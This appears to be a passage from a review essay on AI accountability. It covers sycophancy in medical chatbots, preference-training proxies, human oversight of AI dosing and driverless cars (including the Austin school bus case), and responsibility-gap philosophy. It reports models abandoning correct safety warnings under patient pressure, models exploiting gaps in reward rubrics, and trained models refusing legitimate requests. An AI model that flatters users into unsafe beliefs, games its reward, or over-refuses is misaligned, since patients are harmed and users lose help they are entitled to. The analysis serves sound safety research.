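| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The drop in the middle is less encouraging than it looks, because 46.3% of replies at that point were too vague to count as safe or unsafe. In one case, a model correctly warned a patient against taking two products that both contained acetaminophen (paracetamol), maintained the warning for three replies, then agreed that taking both was fine.

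GPT-5.4-Mini agreed with the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its replies over the whole conversation, compared with 67.9% for the worst model. The test didn't include the leading companies' strongest models, and it can't show how much of the problem comes from preference training. A further limitation is that another language model graded the replies, although its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 100 conversations from one model.

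The first row matters most for training. Raters who compare only opening replies would see mostly safe advice, and a test limited to those replies would miss nearly all the failures Joy and Farhan found.

### What later work has reduced

Casper and colleagues classed sycophancy as tractable, and developers can reduce it sharply on narrow tests. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to explain why one drug was safer than another, when both names referred to the same drug. Three GPT models complied every time, although earlier tests had shown that they could match the names. When the prompt allowed refusal and reminded the models to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases.

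Training on 300 examples helped too. It raised GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate for such requests about cancer drugs, which the examples didn't cover, from 12% to 100%, but the model also declined 5 of 20 legitimate requests. Instructions are less effective against sustained pressure. Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe agreement in Joy and Farhan's conversations from 58% to about 44%.

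Casper and colleagues classed the difficulty of judging complex outputs as a fundamental problem. Verifiable rewards avoid it where a program can check the result, such as whether a calculated dose matches a formula or a simulated car hits anything. In those cases, a confident tone doesn't increase the reward. But a program checks only what its designers thought of, as the school bus example showed, and it can't determine how best to answer a frightened patient.

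Expert rubrics, such as ProMedical's, can cover more of this, but they are still proxies, and in training a model can learn to exploit whatever they leave out.

Other researchers keep safety separate from the rest of the reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) describes Safe RLHF, in which raters label quality and safety separately and developers then maximise quality subject to a limit on harm. If the limit applies to average harm, it can still permit rare disasters. A limit of one harmful answer in 1,000 would allow a system to fail every patient with a condition that affects one in 10,000.

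Raters can also give reasons for their preferences. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had people compare clips from a car-racing game. An ordinary preference could count as 0.75, while a preference could count as 1 if the rater rejected the other clip as unsafe, which gave safety more influence on the reward model. Users first drove in a learned simulator, where they could safely create examples of dangerous driving. The researchers report that adding reasons could make the car safer, but sometimes made it perform worse or less safe in another respect.

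Lin and Brown offer a more optimistic view of ordinary preferences. People with different goals may still share an aversion to danger, and a reward model can learn it from their choices. Suppose every user subtracts a penalty $K$ for an unsafe step. Lin and Brown prove that a reward model trained on unlimited preferences will rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if

$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|$$

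where $L$ is the number of steps and $r_{\text{user}}$ is the reward from a user's personal goals. If a trajectory has 50 steps and no step is worth more than 1 point to anyone, $K$ must exceed 100. One unsafe step then outweighs anything a user could gain.

So crowd preferences can contain safety information that nobody wrote down as a rule. But the proof assumes unlimited data and raters who always recognise danger, so it doesn't cover a case with only five examples of a rare hazard. In simulations where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others, the reward model still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it also gave too much reward to the majority's personal goals. Lin and Brown therefore learn a set of safe behaviours from the preferences and train a controller to combine them for new tasks. They report far fewer safety violations, mostly in simulated control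 tasks.

### Reasonable steps and negligent testing

The blood thinner model from earlier might have come to recommend an overdose through the combined work of several groups. The raters preferred short, firm answers and had no kidney results. The data team sampled questions in proportion to how often people ask them, and the engineers chose a value of $\beta$ that had worked well on other models. Each group could defend what it did, and nobody chose to overdose the patient. Their shares of blame may therefore add up to much less than the seriousness of the harm would suggest.

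Testing is different because identifiable people decide what to check and whether to release the model. For a hazard that occurs in 1 of 10,000 cases, testers would need about 30,000 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But a company that knows about the hazard can write 100 questions about patients with poor kidney function in a few days. If it knew and didn't check, it can't excuse itself by saying the error emerged from training.

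The GPT-4o update involved both kinds of failure. Adding users' ratings to the reward was defensible, and the sycophancy seems to have been unintended. But OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk, its own guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. The testers' doubts were vague and the numbers looked good, which makes the launch look more like poor judgment than recklessness, but people at the company still made the decision. OpenAI accepts that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

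Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable developer would have taken at the time, so a wrong decision isn't necessarily negligent. The standard of care changes as knowledge spreads. In early 2025, a company could have argued that testing for sycophancy before release wasn't yet normal practice. That argument would be much harder to make for a company that releases a medical chatbot now without checking how it responds when patients push back.

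## Human oversight during use: what it requires and how well it works

Tests before release will miss some errors, so developers, hospitals and regulators count on a person to catch the rest while the system is in use. That person may be a doctor reading a recommendation, a driver supervising a car, or an agent in a distant office. How much safety they add depends on whether they can notice an error and respond in time.

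### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer needs four things to do this:

| Condition | A doctor checking a dose | A driver supervising a Level 2 car |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the order before the patient gets the drug | The brakes respond soon enough to prevent a collision |
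| Epistemic access (knowing enough) | She can see the kidney results and knows what they mean | The driver sees the cyclist and realises the car isn't slowing |
| Self-control | She is alert and has time to think | The driver's attention hasn't drifted after an uneventful hour |
| Fitting intentions | She wants the right dose more than a quick end to the appointment | The driver wants to prevent a crash, not to see what the car will do |

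These are matters of degree, and a serious lack of any one can make the others ineffective. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Telling that person to concentrate won't help much. Workplace rules can also either improve or weaken oversight. If a doctor has to justify every override in writing but never an acceptance, she may check more carefully, or she may accept a dose she doubts to avoid the form.

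On this account, a person with causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and an effective overseer is a responsible person who also has the right intentions. A hospital that hides the kidney results from its doctor therefore loses both a safeguard and much of its case for blaming her. The account needs some care about timing, though, because a driver who gets drunk has little self-control when the car fails but is still to blame for getting drunk.

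People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. People can feel blameless when they aren't, but an overseer who feels that her decisions don't affect the outcome has less reason to pay attention.

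### Meaningful human control and mere signatures

Meaningful human control, a related idea, grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for its effects.

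Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system. A driverless car could meet both if it reliably stopped for children and someone at the company understood where it might fail. A car with an attentive driver could still fail the tracking condition if its software responded to passengers' comfort but ignored the flashing lights on a school bus.

Preference training makes both conditions, tracking and tracing, harder to confirm. The reward may reflect an answer's tone rather than its safety, so it's unclear which reasons the system tracks. Tracing is harder to confirm because the raters knew little about the product and the doctor knew little about the training.

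A signature alone doesn't show control or oversight. Suppose a doctor has to approve 120 AI-drafted medication lists in an hour, one every 30 seconds. She can reject any of them but has no time to open the patients' charts. An investigator can use her signature to find out whom to ask, but it's poor evidence that anyone checked the drugs.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial control rooms, before modern AI. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Operators who seldom run the process by hand lose practice, yet they need their skills most in the unusual situations that the automation can't handle. The paper also cited research suggesting that even motivated people can't pay attention for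 more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, turns this into an argument about law. He examined 41 documents, 23 of them passed or proposed legislation, that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. His argument has three steps:

1. People can't reliably do what the policies ask. They accept wrong outputs and often override correct ones.
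2. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures officials and the public, so governments adopt systems they would otherwise reject.
3. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line operator instead of the people who chose the system.

For the first step, Green cites police in London who judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. For the third step, he describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

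Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. But a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that can't change any is useless.

The second step matters most for medicine and driving. Suppose a hospital would reject a dosing model that recommends a dangerous dose in more than 1 of 10,000 cases if no doctor checked its recommendations, but would accept one that does so in 5 of 10,000 because a doctor will check. If doctors catch 40% of these errors, 3 in 10,000 still reach patients. That is three times the stricter limit, even though the doctors prevented real harm. Doctors would have to catch 80% of the errors to meet that limit.

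However, the argument depends on the hospital lowering its standard. If it would have bought the same model anyway, catching 40% of the errors is much better than catching none. Most of Green's evidence also concerns government risk scores, and some of it counts against the argument. He notes that staff using a child welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors.

### Redesigning the overseer's job

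Other researchers propose giving overseers a job they can do. Sterz and colleagues suggest training people on examples of the system's mistakes, selecting the outputs that most need review, and having people form their own judgment before they see the system's. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on the psychology of work to argue that overseers who master the system and find their contribution meaningful should be better able, and more willing, to intervene. It is reasonable to treat boredom as a fault in the job, but people don't necessarily catch more errors when their job is more satisfying.

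Green accepts that some redesigns help, particularly asking people for a preliminary decision. But he points out that judging a prediction can be harder than making one, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He also argues that even a perfect overseer wouldn't justify a system that governments shouldn't use at all. He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm is appropriate and that any human oversight works, then obtain public approval.

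The two approaches are compatible. A regulator could require a hospital to show that its doctors catch most planted dosing errors in a simulation before the hospital counts their review as a safeguard. If the doctors don't, the hospital can redesign their job or reject the model.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Randomised trials show that wrong advice can mislead even trained doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who saw only correct suggestions. After statistical adjustment,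 the gap was 14 percentage points.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a larger experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, avoids this problem by also measuring accuracy without AI. In it, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them how the model had reached its answer didn't significantly reduce this loss.

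AI can still be useful when oversight is imperfect. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate, but their overall performance improved. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the errors they caused larger.

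All three experiments used cases or images, not patients under the participants' care, and the first two contained far more errors than doctors would expect from a product on the market. The effect of rarer errors is hard to predict, because a doctor who meets one wrong answer in 1,000 has fewer chances to be misled but also less reason to check. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because it's rational for people to focus on other things.

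### Skill after routine AI use

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. They studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, measuring the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

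That share fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of basic training is unlikely to explain the fall. If they had lost skill, they had also become worse at noticing polyps that the AI missed.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because the researchers didn't assign patients at random to the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors' workload may have changed. The researchers also didn't measure how long the effect lasts or test whether practice without AI would reverse it. Still, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch AI errors now has reason to measure their unaided performance from time to time.

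### Drivers who look but don't act

Supervising a Level 2 car is close to the task that Bainbridge thought people couldn't sustain. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. The participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on.

Keeping a driver's eyes on the road may not be enough to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about 30 minutes, after which the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its path. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle, some apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks where drivers are looking would not have detected this mistake.

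A Level 3 feature lets drivers look away but requires them to take over when necessary. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator test of 26 drivers at 70 miles per hour. The median driver took 4.6 seconds to resume control after a request, or 6.1 seconds when reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

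The requests weren't urgent, so drivers can presumably respond faster in an emergency. But to take over, a driver has to understand the situation as well as take hold of the wheel. The range matters more than the median, because a system that allows only the median time gives about half of its drivers too little time.

### Remote assistance

Companies that operate driverless cars employ remote agents to advise the software when it can't resolve a situation. These agents usually don't drive. *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time. A recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 Waymo vehicles. If all of them were on the road at once, there would be about 44 cars per agent.

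No one can watch 44 cars continuously, so agents mostly respond to requests. The protection they provide therefore depends on the software recognising that it needs help. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the agent's role only after the collision, when the agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb.

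Self-driving companies disclose little about how their remote agents work. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies questioned refused to say how often agents intervene. Without knowing how many requests agents handle, outsiders can't tell whether one known mistake is rare or one of many. The report also says that half of Waymo's agents work overseas and need only a local driving licence, and that average communication delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across companies.

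Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, gave more detail about working conditions. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says agents work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks, training on fatigue and limits on personal devices. Aurora says its trucks pull over safely if nobody responds, which covers an agent who is absent or slow but not one who confidently gives a wrong answer.

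### The Austin school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside came towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

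A Waymo car sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, and another followed the Waymo car. Nobody crashed, but Texas law required all six drivers or operators to stop.

The agent had causal power, since the car moved after the answer. It is much less clear whether the agent had enough information, because the published account doesn't describe what images the agent saw, how long the agent had to answer or how many other requests were waiting. Markey's office suggests that a slow connection or the lack of a US licence may have contributed. Neither seems a likely explanation on its own. A car that waits while several others pass doesn't need an answer within a fraction of a second, and the agent was in Michigan,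 whereas the staff without US licences work overseas.

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is weakest when the software most needs help. If it requests advice because it can't detect whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. A safer design might keep the car stationary until two agents agree, or assume any stopped school bus has its signals active unless there is strong evidence otherwise, though the car would sometimes wait needlessly.

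The January case also differs from the fault Waymo had already tried to fix. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its signals were still active. In January the car did the same, but only after a person had answered its question. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause, so it's too early to divide the blame between the agent, the prompt and the software.

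People other than the agent could have reduced the risk. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. Green's institutional oversight would focus on these decisions about when and where to operate, because improving them could prevent far more incidents than improving one agent's answer.

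### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
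- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 26 adds duties for deployers, such as hospitals, which have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties fit three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions fairly well, though the law barely addresses an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list of duties for mixing precise requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones. The list also mentions interpreting a system's output but not its input, although a doctor can't judge a dose without knowing which kidney result the model used. Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, given that the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had already had 20 hours of AI training.

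Providers don't have to comply yet. An amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the category medical devices usually fall into. Article 14 largely doesn't apply to cars, because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle-approval rules. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those rules.

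### When oversight becomes training data

Preference training adds a problem that the control rooms Bainbridge described didn't have. If a company trains the next version of a system on overrides and takeovers, the overseer's decisions are both safety checks and training data. An overseer who defers too readily lets an error through and may also train the next version to treat it as correct.

The effect depends on how the company treats acceptances. In the framework described earlier, Singh and colleagues treat an acceptance as evidence that a recommendation is better than the clinician's default action:

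$$P(\text{accept}) = \text{sigmoid}\left(w\,[R(\text{recommended}) - R(\text{default})]\right)$$

Suppose a model keeps recommending an overdose to similar patients, and every clinician has the same weight, $w = 1$. If clinicians reject the overdose 60% of the time, its fitted reward is 0.41 below the default, so training discourages it. If they reject it only 40% of the time, its reward is 0.41 above the default, so training encourages it. Those rejections still protect 40% of the current patients, but training on the clinicians' records makes the model more likely to recommend the overdose to later patients.

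More data wouldn't solve this. Singh and colleagues estimate that one clinician could produce 10,000 to 15,000 records in six months, but if most acceptances are uncritical, a larger dataset only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Their proposal to weight clinicians' responses by competence could help once patient outcomes are available. Until then, uncritical acceptances count as much as informed ones and favour whatever the system already recommends. Singh and colleagues suggest starting with cautious weights and checking for clinicians whose responses hardly vary. Weighting by competence would also amplify any mistaken habit that the most skilled clinicians share.

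A company could avoid treating silence as approval by training only on overrides or takeovers. It would then learn mainly about errors that people notice. Suppose a system makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in a month, and overseers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training on their corrections removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones:

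| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 74 | about 9 |
| Errors missed | 26 | about 19 |
| Share caught | 74% | 33% |

The new system is safer, but by much less than the override count suggests. The overseers override 88% fewer errors but miss only 28% fewer. They are just as skilled as before, yet they now catch a third of the errors instead of three-quarters. If they relax because the month was quiet, they will catch an even smaller share.

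If a company used its agents' answers as training labels, a wrong "No" like the one in Austin would teach the software that a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms was inactive. The next car might drive past without requesting help. The bus's cameras exposed the Austin mistake, so engineers could correct the label, but many wrong answers would leave no such evidence. NTSB doesn't say whether Waymo trains on agents' answers. Interiano says Aurora records remote sessions and reviews them for "product enhancements", which could mean training data, better software tools or both.

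Companies can weaken the loop by collecting some judgments that the system hasn't influenced. A doctor could record her own dose before seeing the recommendation, at least in a random sample of cases. Researchers already suggest this order to reduce automation bias. It would also produce a better label, because any agreement would be between two separate judgments. Independent reviewers could check a sample of accepted recommendations and uninterrupted drives in the same way. Singh and colleagues also recommend testing recommendations that the system has stopped making.

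## The responsibility gap: the argument and the replies

A company could release a system that injures someone even though the raters were careful, the tests were reasonable and the overseer was attentive. It may then be hard to name anyone who deserves blame. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases leave a gap in responsibility and whether a gap would matter.

### Matthias's argument

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that a machine that learns can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. With ordinary products, the instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thought that learning machines fit neither pattern, because their behaviour depends partly on experience that neither the maker nor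 the user chose. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers of a learning system can't predict or control its particular outputs.
3. Its users can't either.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm those outputs cause.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer did the best anyone could, so a healthy patient who receives a frightening diagnosis can't justly blame him, provided people knew the program's limits beforehand. Having an expert check each result isn't an option, because the program is meant for places without one.

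Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap in morality and law.

### How the premises apply to preference training

Matthias's claim that makers can't predict outputs relies heavily on the example of systems that keep learning during use. These systems learn by trial and error, so he regards their errors as an unavoidable feature rather than a flaw. But the medical and driving systems described so far mostly learn before release or between versions, so their developers can test a fixed version before any patient or passenger depends on it.

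Testing can show roughly how often a model goes wrong, though not what it will recommend for each patient. Suppose a dosing model recommends an overdose once in 5,000 cases, and hospitals will use it 200,000 times a year. The company can expect about 40 overdoses a year, even if it can't know who will receive them. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But the company can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which patients would be harmed, any more than a water company could if it expected to poison 40 customers a year.

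His claim about control has a similar weakness. Developers don't choose each output, but they choose the raters, instructions, tests and release date. Coyne notes that tiny changes in the wording of a question can substantially affect people's answers, so a company influences the labels before it sees any. It can also prevent the model from naming a dose until someone enters a kidney test result. All these decisions change the risk to patients. Matthias accepts something close to this when he says a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it may matter most to an injured patient.

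Users differ in how much they know and control. A doctor who has the kidney results on her screen can judge the dose and refuse it, while a passenger asleep in a Level 4 car can do neither. Matthias says that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them. That applies to the passenger, and perhaps to a doctor whose model detects patterns in a scan that no human can see, but not to the doctor with the kidney results.

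The argument also considers only makers and users. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) looks beyond them in discussing the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. Uber chose to test unfinished features on public roads, and state authorities allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. A hospital's managers and a medical regulator could have similar roles in a dosing error.

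These objections greatly reduce the number of cases Matthias's argument covers. It still applies where no reasonable test would have revealed the error and no user could have caught it.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A software update, a new camera and raters' preference for smooth braking combine to cause a crash that nobody could have predicted |
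| Moral accountability | People able to explain their reasons to those affected | A doctor can't tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis with a model's help |
| Public accountability | A public body able to explain and defend its decisions | A public health service uses a private company's model to decide who gets a scan first, and the company won't disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | An engineer believes her job is to raise a driving model's comfort score and that cyclists are another team's concern |

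Matthias's argument concerns culpability. The other gaps can exist even when someone is clearly to blame, or when nobody has suffered any harm. For example, a company may be at fault for releasing an untested model, but knowing this doesn't help a doctor explain last week's diagnosis. The health service might rank every patient correctly and still owe the public an explanation it can't give.

Active responsibility can fail in two ways. The engineer in the table doesn't realise that protecting cyclists is part of her job. A colleague might realise it but lack the skill to test for the danger, or the courage to tell a manager that the release should wait. Preference training may encourage the engineer's mistake because it divides the work into such small tasks. Someone who writes instructions for raters could easily think of the job as improving data rather than preventing collisions.

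Making a model explainable wouldn't close all four gaps. Experts might reconstruct its reasoning months after a crash even though nobody could have foreseen the crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people can be culpable even when nobody can explain the system. A manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road could deserve blame for that decision.

Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that doctors can account for their own use of an opaque model without a full explanation of how it works. A doctor could explain her decision by telling her patient how well the model had performed on similar scans, what she saw on this one, and why she agreed with the model's diagnosis. If she had accepted the diagnosis without looking at the scan, she would have much less to tell the patient.

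### Many hands

In some cases that look like responsibility gaps, several people are at fault but outsiders can't identify them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in 1996. She returned to it with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which treats blame as a combination of causing a harm and acting faultily. When many people build a system, it is hard to tell who caused what, even if some of them clearly acted badly.

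Suppose the person who wrote the instructions for a dosing model's raters forgot to mention kidney tests, a data manager read complaints about missing warnings and ignored them, a tester skipped the rare cases to meet a deadline, and an executive approved the release without reading the test report. A patient who suffers a bleed may never discover any of this, but someone with complete records could identify four people at fault. If nobody really was responsible, that person would instead find that everyone had acted reasonably.

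From outside the company, the patient can't tell which of these is true, so the company has an incentive to describe a series of ordinary failures as an unforeseeable result of training. Nissenbaum also identified "bugs" as a barrier to accountability, because developers can avoid responsibility by treating software errors as inevitable. Developers can now use the claim that "the behaviour emerged during training" in the same way. That claim is true of nearly everything a preference-trained system does, so it can't excuse any particular error.

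Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw the distinction differently, treating the problem of many hands as one cause of culpability gaps. The difference matters when each person's fault is tiny. If slight carelessness by each of 1,000 raters led to a death, it might be unfair to blame any of them for it. Each would still bear some responsibility, but perhaps too little to justify a serious response.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

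Sometimes people do assign blame, but to the wrong person or in the wrong proportion. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how an operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails. The term comes from the crumple zone that protects a car's driver, but here the operator takes the harm, which protects the technology and its reputation.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, and a substitute reading misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began. Early news reports nonetheless focused on human error, mostly that of the operators. Elish argues only that the operators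 received more of the blame than their control over events justified, not that they did nothing wrong.

Rules can have the same effect. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The pilots were therefore the only part of the system that could officially have malfunctioned. Similarly, if a medical company specified that a doctor must check every dose, its model could recommend an overdose and the product would still be working as specified.

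Operators don't always become crumple zones. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to deliver massive overdoses in six known accidents. The manufacturer took the blame, not the hospital technicians. Elish points out that the technicians' only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. Nissenbaum uses the same accidents to illustrate the problem of many hands, because many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine.

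Doctors who use a dosing model are more exposed to blame than those technicians. The hospital's records show who accepted the recommendation, when, and which test results she could have opened. The preference labels and test reports are in the company's files, if they still exist. The hospital's records are easier to find, and an investigator who starts with them will examine the doctor's actions first.

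The related term in medicine is "liability sink", by analogy with a heat sink, the metal part that draws heat away from a computer chip. The clinician, or her insurer, absorbs the legal cost of an error that other people largely caused. Elish uses a similar phrase, "liability sponges", for human operators, but her main concern is public blame, which doesn't always fall on the person who pays. Newspapers could condemn a doctor whose hospital pays the compensation, and a court could find another doctor liable even though her colleagues think she did nothing wrong.

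### The case against the gap

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes sceptics, who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, from people who accept that they exist but see little reason for concern. The sceptics include Daniel Tigard, Johannes Himmelreich, and Sebastian Köhler and his co-authors.

Köhler and his co-authors think everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to apply to new technology. People already answer for things they can't fully control. A dog's owner doesn't choose whom it bites, but she is responsible for letting it off the lead near children. Himmelreich argues that a military commander can similarly be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does without directing each of its actions. Tigard emphasises that responsibility takes several forms, so someone who doesn't deserve blame may still have to answer for what happened.

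A sceptic can argue that there is no responsibility gap. If someone exposed the patient to an unreasonable risk, that person is responsible, even if they couldn't have predicted the exact error. If nobody did, the harm was an accident, and nobody ought to take the blame.

One of Matthias's own examples makes this hard to answer. He imagines a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible, so society bears the loss. If this is acceptable for an ordinary machine, it's unclear why the same result should threaten morality when the machine can learn. Matthias could reply that learning machines will make such losses much more common, and that we can't avoid using them. But an increase in these losses isn't a new kind of moral problem.

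The dilemma works only if people can tell which risks are unreasonable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar objection to Simpson and Müller, who accept that AI may cause harms for which nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller note that bridges sometimes collapse despite every reasonable precaution, and that people accept this as long as the risks are fairly distributed and as low as technology allows. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but the standards for AI are still in dispute. If the companies' own experts set them, they might honestly conclude that they did everything they could, even though a well-informed outsider would have expected more.

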